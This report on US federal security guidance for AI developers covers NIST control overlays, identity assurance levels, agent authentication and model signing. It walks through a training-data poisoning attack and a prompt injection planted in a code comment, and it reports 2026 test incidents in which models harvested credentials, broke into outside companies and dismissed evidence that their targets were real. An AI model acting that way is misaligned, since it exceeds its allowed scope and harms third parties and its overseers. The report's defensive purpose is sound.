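Testing matters more for AI than for most software because, as Megas and colleagues note under ID.RA-07, it can be impossible to know what a change to a model will do without making it and testing the result. They recommend version control for training data and configuration settings as well as code. This at least lets a developer find out which change caused a problem.

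### Monitoring and incidents

The developer has to monitor the system during training and after release. Under DE.CM-01, Megas and colleagues recommend logging AI traffic separately from other network traffic so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system caused an event. DE.CM-09, which they give priority 1, extends monitoring to the inputs and outputs of AI systems and to code that the systems write and run. The corresponding control in the overlay outline is SI-04(02), automated monitoring in real time. NIST wants this monitoring to detect attempts to poison a model and queries that could be extracting information about it.

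If something goes wrong, Megas and colleagues suggest reducing the model's access to data, tools and networks, finding the cause in the logs, and restoring a stable version of the model and, if necessary, an earlier dataset. In December 2025 they gave this outcome, ID.IM-04, priority 3, although they stress that 3 doesn't mean unimportant. After the summer's break-ins, the next draft will probably give it a higher priority.

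Reverting to an earlier version is also less reliable than it is with ordinary software. Megas and colleagues note under PR.IR-03 that older models may share the flaw and that building a new one that resists it may be difficult. A developer might then have to choose between running a model with a known weakness and shutting the service down.

The October practices cover incidents that existing guidance handled poorly. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits set by its operator. A conventional cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system and need not involve hacking. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment could qualify. If an attacker tricked the agent into making the payment, however, the agencies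 count the action as instructed, so it would be an ordinary security incident.

The ten practices run from preparation to public reporting. A developer should build mechanisms to stop an agent quickly, practice using them, and set up a way for outsiders to report problems. Two of the ten are notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Both are voluntary, so a company that doesn't disclose an incident breaks no rule in this document.

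NIST is still working on its general advice in this area. It held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and then published a final report, IR 8621, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November. The report lists new resources for model developers and an update to SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guide, as future work.

### One threat from start to finish

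NIST's January outline includes a use case in which a model reads sensor data, predicts which equipment will fail, and orders repairs. Suppose a federal agency uses such a model for its pumps and retrains it every month. Someone with access to the stored data finds several hundred readings taken just before breakdowns and relabels them as normal. After the next retraining, the model stops warning about overheating pumps.

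For this attack, the table lists the profile's outcomes, the specific controls that correspond to them, and the evidence for those controls. The last column is an inference, because the outline contains no instructions for assessors. It is based on the general approach in SP 800-53A, NIST's companion guide to assessing controls, in which an assessor examines records, interviews staff and tests whether safeguards work.

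| What the agency needs to do | Profile outcome | Control | Evidence an assessor might request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what the data should contain | ID.AM-07 | SR-04, provenance | An inventory giving each dataset's source, version and hash |
| Limit who can change it | PR.AA-05 | AC-06, least privilege | A list of accounts that can edit the data, with a reason for each |
| Notice unauthorized changes | PR.DS-01 | SI-07, integrity checks; SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Results of past checks, and an alert triggered by altering a test copy |
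| Recover | PR.DS-11 | CP-09, backups | A record showing that staff restored a clean dataset and retrained the model |

Much of the protection against tampering comes from AC-06, which limits each account to the access it needs. The service that collects sensor readings needs to add data, but the service that trains the model only needs to read it. If the agency sets permissions that way, an attacker who steals the training service's credentials can't use them to relabel the data. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account still can, so the agency also needs SI-07, which covers integrity checks. The agency can record a hash of the data when the readings arrive, store the hash where that administrator can't change it, and check the data against it before training.

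An agency trying to do this from the current drafts would have to fill in some gaps. NIST proposes adding SR-04 and SI-07 to the overlay but has not written an AI-specific explanation for them. The two drafts also don't fully match. For ID.AM-07, Megas and colleagues cite the catalog controls CM-12, CM-13 and SI-12. The outline includes none of these, although it proposes one enhancement to SI-12. It also omits CP-09, probably because NIST assumes that the agency already has the moderate baseline in place.

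A more careful attacker could defeat every safeguard in the table by tampering with the sensors. The false readings would arrive through the approved channel, and the agency would hash them, back them up and train on them. To catch this, the agency would need to check whether the data makes sense. It could compare the readings with maintenance records, or test each new model on a set of past breakdowns that it keeps out of the training pipeline. The outline's SA-15(01), on quality metrics, could cover the second test, but only if someone includes it.

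### Do ordinary controls miss what is peculiar to AI?

One objection to this approach is that NIST is fitting AI into a catalog designed for other systems. NIST accepts part of the premise. In its August 2025 concept paper for the overlays, it acknowledged that AI brings risks "distinct from traditional software", particularly to models and training data, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). Megas and colleagues add that AI systems are more opaque and less predictable than other computer systems, and that some of their vulnerabilities are inherent in the model.

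NIST says that AI systems run on ordinary computers, so their security is closely tied to the security of those computers. NIST argues that the existing controls give organizations a common technical foundation, and that overlays can adapt those controls and identify the most important ones. Organizations can also use the playbook for NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to the trustworthiness of AI more broadly. They can adopt whichever suggestions from the playbook and the overlays apply to them.

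This answer is mostly convincing for theft and tampering. A thief who wants model weights has to get past logins, permissions and network boundaries, which security teams already know how to strengthen. Megas and colleagues consider protecting stored training data of the utmost importance to AI, but think the remedies, such as encryption and backups, are the same as for other software. Even in the July break-in, OpenAI's agents collected stored passwords and keys, and managing those is a routine security task.

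The practices in the federal documents are weaker against dangers that come from how a model behaves. Megas and colleagues compare two services that retrieve information from a database. One uses conventional queries, so its operator can tightly control what it returns. The other uses AI to find material by meaning, so what it shares is harder to control. An access control can keep a file away from the model entirely, but it can't ensure that a model with legitimate access will reveal only the appropriate parts.

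The January outline covers 11 sample controls, six of which go beyond the moderate baseline, and does not change the required wording of any of the 11. Ten receive only additional explanation, and the other, RA-05, also receives a suggested scanning schedule. Some of the explanation is useful, especially for AC-06, but an organization could meet the formal requirement while ignoring it. NIST could still make larger changes, as it has asked reviewers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

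NIST develops an overlay by matching known attacks on AI to controls in the catalog, setting aside the controls it assumes an organization already has, and tailoring the rest. The result depends heavily on the list of attacks it starts from. The January outline uses a taxonomy finalized in March 2025, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. A draft successor, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), appeared on November 9 as SP 2400-102 and concentrates on attacks against AI agents. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on the draft until December 18, so it may have to match attacks to controls again before it finishes the first overlay. The overlay for agents is last in the planned order.

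## How should staff and customers prove who they are?

Permissions and logs are only useful if the developer knows who is behind each account. The main federal document on the subject is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), finalized in July 2025. It covers employees, contractors and private individuals who use government systems over a network, and private organizations can adopt it voluntarily. NIST did not write it specifically for AI developers, but their staff and customers log in much as everyone else does.

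### Proofing and authentication have separate levels

Identity proofing happens once, when someone opens an account, and establishes which real person is behind it. Authentication happens at every login after that, and establishes that the same person has come back. NIST rates the two separately because a service may need a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a company can be nearly certain that today's customer is the one who signed up last year without ever having learned her name. (NIST has a third scale, for cases where one organization accepts another's login.)

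NIST's volume on identity proofing, SP 800-63A-4, divides proofing into three steps. The organization first collects enough information and documents to single out one real person. It then checks that the documents are genuine and the information is accurate. Finally, it confirms that the documents belong to the person presenting them.

The identity assurance levels, IAL1 to IAL3, set how thorough these steps must be. At IAL1, the organization checks basic details against reliable records, mainly to stop automated sign-ups and invented identities. IAL2 requires more evidence and stricter checks to stop attackers who use stolen documents or simple forgeries. At IAL3, a trained agent meets the applicant in person and records a biometric, such as a fingerprint. The 2025 revision added protections against deepfakes and faked camera feeds, according to NIST's presentation of the changes.

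These levels matter to an AI developer that hires remotely. If the company hires an impostor under someone else's name, it will issue him a genuine security key, and all his logins will be technically sound.

SP 800-63B-4, the authentication volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), defines three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3. Each level specifies how many different kinds of proof, called factors, a user must present. A factor is something the user knows, has or is.

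| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | One factor; a password is enough | Two factors, such as a password and a code from a phone | Two factors, one of them a private key that cannot leave its hardware |
| Phishing-resistant login | Optional | The service must offer it | Required |
| Time before a new login | 30 days at most, recommended | 24 hours at most, recommended | 12 hours at most, required |
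| Idle time before a new login | No set limit | 1 hour at most, recommended | 15 minutes at most, recommended |

The guidelines restrict some popular login methods. Many passkeys, which replace passwords with a private key, sync between a user's devices through a cloud account. Temoshok and colleagues allow these at AAL2 but not at AAL3, because a key that can be copied could end up somewhere the employer doesn't control. Codes sent by text message or phone call are still permitted at AAL2, but an organization that uses them has to offer an alternative and plan for when they become unacceptable. A fingerprint or face scan is never sufficient by itself, and the guidelines prohibit voice matching.

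### Why a fake site can relay a code but not a key

Two-factor login stops an attacker who has only a password, but it may not stop one who can get the user to a fake website. Suppose an engineer logs in at work with a password and a six-digit code from an app, and someone sends her a link to a convincing copy of the login page.

1. She types her password into the fake page, and the attacker's server immediately enters it on the real one.
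2. The real site asks for her code, so the fake page asks for it too.
3. She reads the code from her phone and types it in. The attacker's server forwards it before it expires.
4. The real site sees a correct password and a correct code, and opens a session for the attacker.

If a user types a single-use six-digit code into a fake login page, an attacker can use it on the real site, because nothing in the code shows where the user typed it. Temoshok and colleagues therefore don't count any method as phishing-resistant if the user copies a code by hand, however quickly the code expires.

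A public-key login replaces the code with a signature tied to the site's address. When the engineer registers a security key, the device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for her company's site. The company stores the public key, and the private key stays in the device. Each later login works like this:

1. The real site sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. Her browser passes the challenge to the security key, along with the address of the page she is actually on.
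3. The device finds the private key for that address and signs the challenge.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key it stored.

On the fake page, the browser gives the device the fake address. The device has no private key for that address, so it sends nothing the attacker can relay, and the engineer is safe even if fooled. Temoshok and colleagues include this in their definition of phishing resistance, which must work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant."

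The guidelines call this method verifier name binding. Federal identity cards use channel binding, in which the card signs data unique to the encrypted connection. Channel binding is somewhat stronger because it works even if an attacker has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real site's address. Both methods satisfy the guidelines.

A phishing-resistant key loses much of its value if the site still accepts a texted code as a backup. An attacker can use a fake login page to tell the user that the key isn't working and ask for the code.

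### How much does multifactor login help?

The most detailed figures come from a Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), which examined business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of the sessions by hand and confirmed 1,525 break-ins to accounts with multifactor login and 15,195 to accounts without it. Most break-ins never reach a reviewer, so the researchers scaled up these counts with a method from epidemiology, using random samples of all accounts to estimate what fraction of break-ins the reviewers had caught.

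The researchers estimated that attackers broke into 0.0079% of accounts with multifactor login and 1.0071% of accounts without it, a reduction in risk of 99.22%. That figure depends heavily on the scaling. The two groups had similar numbers of accounts, but their confirmed break-ins differ by a factor of ten and the final estimates by a factor of about 120. Even a factor of ten would be a large benefit, a reduction of around 90%. But this was not a randomized trial, and organizations that turn on multifactor login may be more careful in other ways. The researchers also worked for a company that sells the product.

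Their second test is more informative about determined attackers. Of 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, they found 7,861 that had multifactor login and where someone had definitely tried the password. The extra factor stopped 98.6% of those attempts. It failed for 1.66% of accounts that used text messages and just under 1% of those that used Microsoft's app. The overall failure rate implies only about 113 break-ins, so the difference between methods is less certain than the overall benefit. None of the methods they compared was phishing-resistant.

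Other estimates are lower. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024), an analysis of two-factor systems, cites Google's report that account thefts fell by 50% after the company turned on two-step login for 150 million accounts. Google was already challenging suspicious logins, which may explain the smaller drop. An earlier Google study, cited by Meyer and colleagues, found that login challenges stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. The last figure matters most for a frontier developer, because its most serious adversaries will use targeted attacks.

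Microsoft (2025) reported that more than 97% of the identity attacks it saw between April and June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords. Almost any second factor stops these attempts. Theft of login tokens by malware accounted for 2.4%, and relay attacks through fake sites for 0.24%. These figures don't measure damage. Guessing requires few resources and is easy to automate, so it will dominate any count of attacks even if the rare ones do most of the harm.

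### What a strong login leaves open

Token theft was ten times as common as relaying in Microsoft's data, and a security key doesn't prevent it. After a login, the site gives the user's browser a secret token, often in a cookie, so that she doesn't have to log in again for every page. An attacker whose malware copies the token can take over the session. *Simple But Not Secure* describes a related weakness in sites that skip the second factor on a "trusted" device. A thief who copies the cookie marking the device as trusted needs only the password to log in.

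Temoshok and colleagues prohibit using "remember my browser" cookies in place of a login, with a narrow exception for idle sessions at AAL2. Their time limits also give a thief less time to use a stolen session, though 12 hours is plenty to copy files. A better remedy is to tie the session to a key on the user's device, so that a copied cookie doesn't work elsewhere. The specification for this was still emerging when they wrote.

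An attacker can also get around a strong login through account recovery, by pretending to be an engineer who has lost her security key. At AAL2, NIST accepts two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a remaining login factor, or a repeat of identity proofing. The same rules apply to an AAL3 account whose owner was proofed at IAL1 or IAL2. Only an owner proofed at IAL3 has to match the biometric from her original proofing appointment. A developer that buys hardware keys for everyone with access to model weights, but has never met those people in person, has therefore protected login better than account recovery.

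Adding a new key has a similar problem. Sakimura (2025), a co-author of the OpenID Connect login standard, objects in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* that someone can add a strong login method during a weakly authenticated session. An attacker with a stolen password could then register his own security key and log in at a higher assurance level than the owner ever did. But if the account already has AAL2 or AAL3 protection, the guidelines require a login at that level to add an equally strong method. The danger is for accounts that have only a password, and for those NIST relies on a separate notification to the owner. An employer can avoid the problem by handing out keys in person on the first day.

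None of this stops an employee from deliberately sharing her credentials. Temoshok and colleagues say that their levels don't cover this and that few technical controls can detect it.

### Mandatory for federal staff, optional for most developers

Federal agencies must require their staff, contractors and partners to use phishing-resistant login for federal information systems, according to Temoshok and colleagues. This requirement comes from a NIST guideline, which is binding outside national security systems because the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-130 requires agencies to apply NIST's guidelines.

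Most federal employees already carry a card suitable for proving who they are. In 2004, President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12, which requires agencies to adopt a common identity card for their employees and contractors. NIST wrote the specification, FIPS 201. The civilian version is the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card and the military version is the Common Access Card. Each has a chip containing private keys, which the holder unlocks with a PIN.

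The card existed for years before agencies had to stop accepting weaker logins. OMB imposed that requirement in January 2022 in M-22-09, a binding memorandum on "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks each request instead of trusting everyone inside the network. OMB gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to require phishing-resistant login from staff, contractors and partners, and told them to stop using texted codes, one-time codes and push notifications for those users. Agencies must offer members of the public a phishing-resistant option but don't have to require it.

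A government developer therefore has little choice about how its engineers log in, while a private developer has a great deal. A private developer's engineers must follow an agency's rules when they log in to its systems, but those rules don't extend to the company's own training cluster. Some defense contracts separately require multifactor authentication. Otherwise, NIST's advice is voluntary for private developers, even for staff who can reach unreleased model weights. Security keys typically cost tens of dollars each, so cost is a poor reason for a frontier developer not to use them.

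### An engineer asks for access to weights

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer needs to examine part of an unreleased model's weights to find out why the model behaves strangely. A careful company could combine the federal recommendations as follows.

1. **Login.** She uses a security key and a PIN, which together meet AAL3. Her session ends after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity.
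2. **Device check.** The system confirms that she is using a company laptop with current security updates. M-22-09 requires agencies to consider at least one such fact about the device.
3. **Least privilege.** Her role allows her to request this model for this project. Her analysis runs inside the restricted area where the weights are stored, and she receives the results but no copy of the file. Her permission expires that evening.
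4. **Second approver.** A colleague from another team reads her reason and approves the request with his own security key. NIST's control catalog calls this dual authorization, AC-03(02), but doesn't include it in any of its baselines, so even an agency with a high-impact system can leave it out.
5. **Log entry.** The system records both people, the laptop, the model, the reason, the time and the amount of data that left the restricted area. Neither of them can edit the record.

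An outsider who has the engineer's password still can't log in. Malware on her laptop might take over her session, but it can do only what her permission allows and her colleague approves. If the engineer herself is the thief, her login and laptop will both pass the checks, so the company depends on the last three steps. She can take only what the analysis returns, and she needs either an accomplice or a careless approver.

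An approver who gets fifty requests a day is quite likely to be careless. Least privilege also helps with this, because a system that handles routine work without exposing the weights produces fewer requests for people to review.

### Proposals to verify customers

Developers know their employees and can issue them hardware, but they know much less about their customers, who may be anywhere and may have signed up with only an email address.

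The most ambitious federal plan was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and certified their procedures to the department each year. A provider with a good enough program for preventing abuse could have applied for an exemption. The rule would also have made providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

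Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025. He revoked Executive Order 14110 that day, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks could in principle have gone ahead, because they rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. But the proposal appears to have stalled, and proposed rules are not binding. The rule would also have done little about misuse of a chatbot, because it was aimed at companies that rent out computers, not those that sell access to a model.

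Developers have introduced their own identity checks for models that are good at hacking. According to Microsoft (2026), two frontier models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, although the network had no defenders. Security teams can use the same abilities to find weaknesses in their own systems, so withholding the models from everyone would deprive those teams of a useful tool. In February 2026, OpenAI began a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals verify their identity to get fuller help with security work and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams. In April, Anthropic initially limited Mythos to selected organizations through Project Glasswing.

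These programs are voluntary company policies, and no federal standard sets how thorough the checks must be. NIST's two scales still offer a way to assess them. A company might examine a security researcher's passport and then let her log in with only a password. Anyone who stole the password could use the dangerous model and be trusted as if they were her. A trusted-access program therefore needs a phishing-resistant login at least as much as it needs strict identity proofing.

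### Distillation and the October bill

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is a different kind of misuse because each request can look harmless. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

CyberScoop reported on a new bill on the subject in October 2026. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) explained that distillation campaigns use hundreds of disposable or resold accounts and false identities to get around geographic restrictions. Limits on each account do little to stop an attacker who can spread the work across hundreds of accounts.

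The proposed AI Cyber Defense Act, from Representatives Pat Harrigan (R-NC) and George Whitesides (D-CA), would direct NIST to write voluntary standards and best practices for preventing distillation attacks. The bill covers foreign entities based in Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, or directed by companies there. NIST's director could also name particular people or organizations. A NIST roundtable of government and industry would write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

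Harrigan argued to Johnson that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost, let the American companies exhaust themselves, and then overtake them. The bill's usefulness doesn't depend on this prediction about China's strategy, because developers lose revenue to cheap imitations whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it.

The hardest part of NIST's job would be defining an attack. The definition would have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve, and a broad one could discourage researchers who study how models answer. It is also awkward to treat American developers as victims because, as Johnson noted, writers, artists and media companies are suing them for training on their work without permission.

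Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, wants stronger measures. She supports another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the use of the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, to sanction Chinese laboratories involved in distillation. She argues that this would give the United States time to develop its models safely. Sanctions don't require a developer to catch every false account, but the government still has to establish who was behind enough of them to justify a listing.

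### Would customer checks work?

Identity proofing would make distillation more expensive. NIST aims IAL1 at automated sign-ups and invented identities, which someone opening hundreds of disposable accounts relies on. Resold accounts are harder to stop. A real person can pass every check with her own documents and then sell her login, and the buyer looks like a returning customer to the developer's systems. Temoshok and colleagues say few technical controls can prevent this kind of willful sharing.

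Developers therefore also have to watch what accounts do. Signs of resale or distillation include many accounts sharing a payment card, or questions that seem to work through a list. But this monitoring raises privacy problems, because people ask chatbots about their health, finances and legal troubles. Linking those conversations to a verified name creates a record that hackers could steal and governments could demand. Hackers could also target the identity documents. Temoshok and colleagues allow a service to authenticate people under pseudonyms, which is probably enough for most chatbot customers.

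The strongest checks also cost too much for general use. IAL3 requires a trained agent to meet each applicant, which is practical for a few hundred employees but not for millions of customers. Even remote checks exclude some honest people, such as those without the right documents. NIST recommends making exceptions for them and having specially trained staff judge unusual cases, which adds to the cost.

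Identity proofing also doesn't necessarily establish what matters to the government. A check can confirm someone's name and address without establishing her nationality, which Anthropic needed to know when it received the Commerce Department's export letter in June 2026. A customer's nationality also reveals little about whom she works for.

The case for checking customers' identities is strongest where few people need access and misuse would be serious, as with a model that can break into networks. It is also fairly strong for businesses that buy answers in bulk, since they already sign contracts and pay large bills. It is weaker for ordinary chatbot users, such as someone who wants help fixing a spreadsheet, because a check would take away some of their privacy and barely inconvenience a company prepared to buy hundreds of accounts.

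## How are AI agents, model files and AI outputs authenticated?

The login rules for staff and customers assume that a person holds the security key, and federal guidance on how AI agents should log in is mostly unfinished. Files and model outputs can't log in, so someone has to vouch for them, usually with a digital signature.

### Why an agent shouldn't borrow a person's login

The quickest way to put an agent to work is to give it an employee's password or run it inside her account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes this as a common pattern that destroys accountability. The log records the employee's and the agent's actions under one name, so if a dataset disappears, investigators can't tell whether she deleted it, her agent did, or someone tricked the agent into deleting it. She could also blame the agent for something she did herself. Security engineers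 call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that people can't credibly deny their own actions. It matters most in areas such as payments and health records.

An agent that uses an employee's login also gets all of her permissions, even though the task may need only one folder. And the company can't cut off the agent's access without locking her out.

Many developers give the agent an API key instead, a long string that a program presents to use a service. This is only a slight improvement. NIST points out that such a key does not verify who is using it and usually gives broad access. People also leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent searching for a way to finish its task may find them.

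NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system operating it. This is feasible inside a company but harder when the agents belong to members of the public. A bank has no control over the agent a customer chooses, and may mistake the agent for the customer if she has shared her password with it. The FIDO standards group is in the early stages of developing credentials that would link an agent to its user.

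### What NIST has produced so far

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began addressing how to authenticate AI agents in February 2026 with a draft concept paper. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes an NCCoE demonstration project on how to identify agents, grant them permissions, link them to the people they act for, log what they do, and track the data that influences them. The paper consists largely of questions, some of them basic, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent.

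*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The center has since released a summary of the comments and two blog posts. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in late October. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments, and its planned main product, a practice guide, does not exist yet.

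CAISI launched a separate program, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, in early 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the program aims to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols so that agents can work securely for their users and with one another. CAISI also asked the public how to secure agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in the replies that NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Companies including Okta and Cloudflare wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, narrow permissions, and a way to revoke both at machine speed.

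The initiative does not appear to have produced a finished standard for agent identity. All of this work is voluntary. However, the law firm Pillsbury told financial institutions that such standards may later influence procurement requirements and supervision.

Two finished documents are more useful today, and both are voluntary for private developers. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that a program presents to a service after login. In May, CISA (2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organizations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent. The agent volume of NIST's control overlays is not yet a full draft.

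### One delegation from start to finish

Existing protocols can handle much of the problem. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and that agent needs a second agent to test the repair.

1. The engineer logs in with her security key. OpenID Connect, a protocol for sharing the result of a login, gives the company's other systems a signed statement of who she is.
2. The coding agent gets its own identity. SPIRE, a program that implements a framework called SPIFFE, checks what software is running and where. If this matches an approved entry, SPIRE issues a certificate that may last only an hour.
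3. The engineer approves the job. Under OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, the company's authorization server issues a token that names both her and the agent. The token allows changes to one code repository and expires in 15 minutes. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests makes it possible to be this specific.
4. The agent presents the token to the repository, which checks the signature, the expiry time, whether the token is meant for this repository, and whether it covers this change. Under another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), the agent also signs each request with a private key that matches a fingerprint in the token. A thief who copies the token without the key can't use it.
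5. The coding agent contacts the testing agent. Each checks the other's certificate over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity, and confirms that the other is in the company's registry of agents. The coding agent then sends the task with a token that is valid only for the testing agent.
6. The testing agent trades that token for a new one through OAuth Token Exchange. The authorization server first checks the testing agent's own identity and whether the coding agent may delegate to it. The new token names the engineer and both agents, allows only test runs, and expires in five minutes.
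7. The test server repeats the checks from step 4 and logs all three names.

Booth and colleagues list OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and OAuth among the standards they may use. They also list SCIM, which can remove an agent's accounts from many systems when the company retires the agent, and the Model Context Protocol, which relies on OAuth and is commonly used to connect agents to tools. The registry and mutual TLS come from the May guidance. TechInformed reported that, under this guidance, operators should refuse any agent or key that the registry doesn't list.

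The handoff in steps 5 and 6 is the least settled part. OAuth Token Exchange doesn't require the second token to be narrower than the first, so the company has to configure its server to require it. Transaction Tokens, a newer specification still in development, would carry the original limits along the whole chain. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that people expect detailed control from identity systems that are still maturing.

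Setting the permissions is harder than checking them. The coding agent may discover that the bug is in a repository its token doesn't cover. If it asks the engineer for approval every time this happens, she will start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to attackers who send so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. If the company grants broad access in advance, it loses most of the benefit of narrow tokens. Some AI companies are trying a compromise in which the user approves a whole plan at the start.

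A more serious problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. If an attacker plants a comment in the code telling the coding agent to insert a flaw, every check still succeeds, because the agent is genuine, its token is valid, and the engineer did authorize changes to this repository. The narrow token does limit the damage to that repository. A commenter on NIST's post argued that the work can drift from what the person intended even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent could convey the intent of its actions, but no protocol in the example checks whether a statement of intent is true.

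### What these standards would have done about the 2026 test incidents

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed or confirmed that models under test had entered real outside systems. The first was OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, covers four cases in which the company's models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

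The table separates the problems in these incidents, because the standards help with some much more than others.

| Problem | Identity standards | Isolation standards |
|---|---|---|
| A test environment had internet access by mistake | Little help, since much of the internet requires no login | Strong help, if the network blocks everything not on an approved list |
| An agent collected stored passwords and keys | Some help, since short-lived tokens tied to a private key are hard to reuse | Some help, if the test environment contains no real credentials |
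| An agent entered an outside company's systems | Little help if it exploited a flaw that bypasses login | Strong help, if its traffic couldn't leave |
| A model discounted evidence that its targets were real | No help | No help with its judgment, but less harm from it |
| Investigators had to work out what happened | Strong help, if each agent had its own name in the logs | Some help, from records at the network gateway |

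Isolation would have prevented more of the harm, and much of the relevant advice is old. NIST's control catalog already included SC-07(05), which blocks network traffic by default, allows only approved exceptions, and is in the baseline for moderate-impact federal systems. Private developers didn't have to follow it, and one that did could still have misconfigured a test network. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October therefore recommend having both people and AI systems attack the containment measures before developers rely on them. Language proposed for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also addresses containment.

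The identity work would have done little to help the companies whose systems the models entered. Booth and colleagues limit their project to agents inside an enterprise and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, and OpenAI's agents were untrusted outsiders to Hugging Face. Starting inside the enterprise is sensible, because a company can issue credentials to its own agents.

The October practices also say that developers should give agents clear instructions about a task's scope and limits. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions wrongly described real systems as simulated. Anthropic still judged the models' behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Accurate instructions would probably have helped, but a developer can't rely on them if it doesn't know that its test network is connected to the internet.

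It is also unclear whether these cases count as "control incidents", because the agencies' definition covers only uninstructed actions, and in a hacking test someone did instruct the model to break into things. But the definition also refers to "explicit or implicit" limits on the task, and a ban on attacking real companies is a clear implicit limit. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which an agent came close to a control incident. A developer that discovers an open internet connection before any model uses it could record that as a near-miss and fix the network.

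### Signatures on model files

A digital signature protects a model on its way from the developer to the server that will run it. The developer computes a hash of each model file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If anyone has altered even one number in the weights, the hashes won't match. SP 800-218A, NIST's final but voluntary supplement on secure AI development, recommends that developers provide hashes or signatures for their models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models in 2025.

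A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the files are safe. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign the poisoned model, and every recipient's check will succeed. Anyone who steals the signing key can sign anything. Similarly, a signature on the malicious package in Anthropic's incident could have identified the account that published it but wouldn't have made the package harmless.

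A software provenance record is a signed statement of how someone produced a file. For a model, it might list the code version, the hashes of the datasets, the earlier model that the developer fine-tuned, and the system that ran the training. SP 800-218A recommends tracking this information for a model and its components. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can search the records for every model trained on it.

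These records are harder to verify for models than for ordinary software. An outsider who doubts a software company's record can sometimes rebuild the program from its source code and compare the two files. Repeating a frontier training run would be extremely expensive, and the result would probably differ anyway, because small variations in the order of calculations across thousands of chips change the final numbers. The recipient mostly has to trust the system that wrote the record, and an insider who controls that system can produce a false record with a valid signature.

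### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a developer check a server before the server can decrypt a model's weights. A chip inside the server provides the signed evidence for this check.

1. As the server starts up, the chip records a hash of each layer of software before it runs.
2. The developer's key server sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs the number and the recorded hashes with a private key that stays inside it.
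4. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
5. If everything matches, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

This makes it much harder to run a copied weight file elsewhere, because the thief's machine can't pass step 4. Some recent AI chips can also keep a model encrypted in memory while it runs, so even the data center's administrator can't easily read it.

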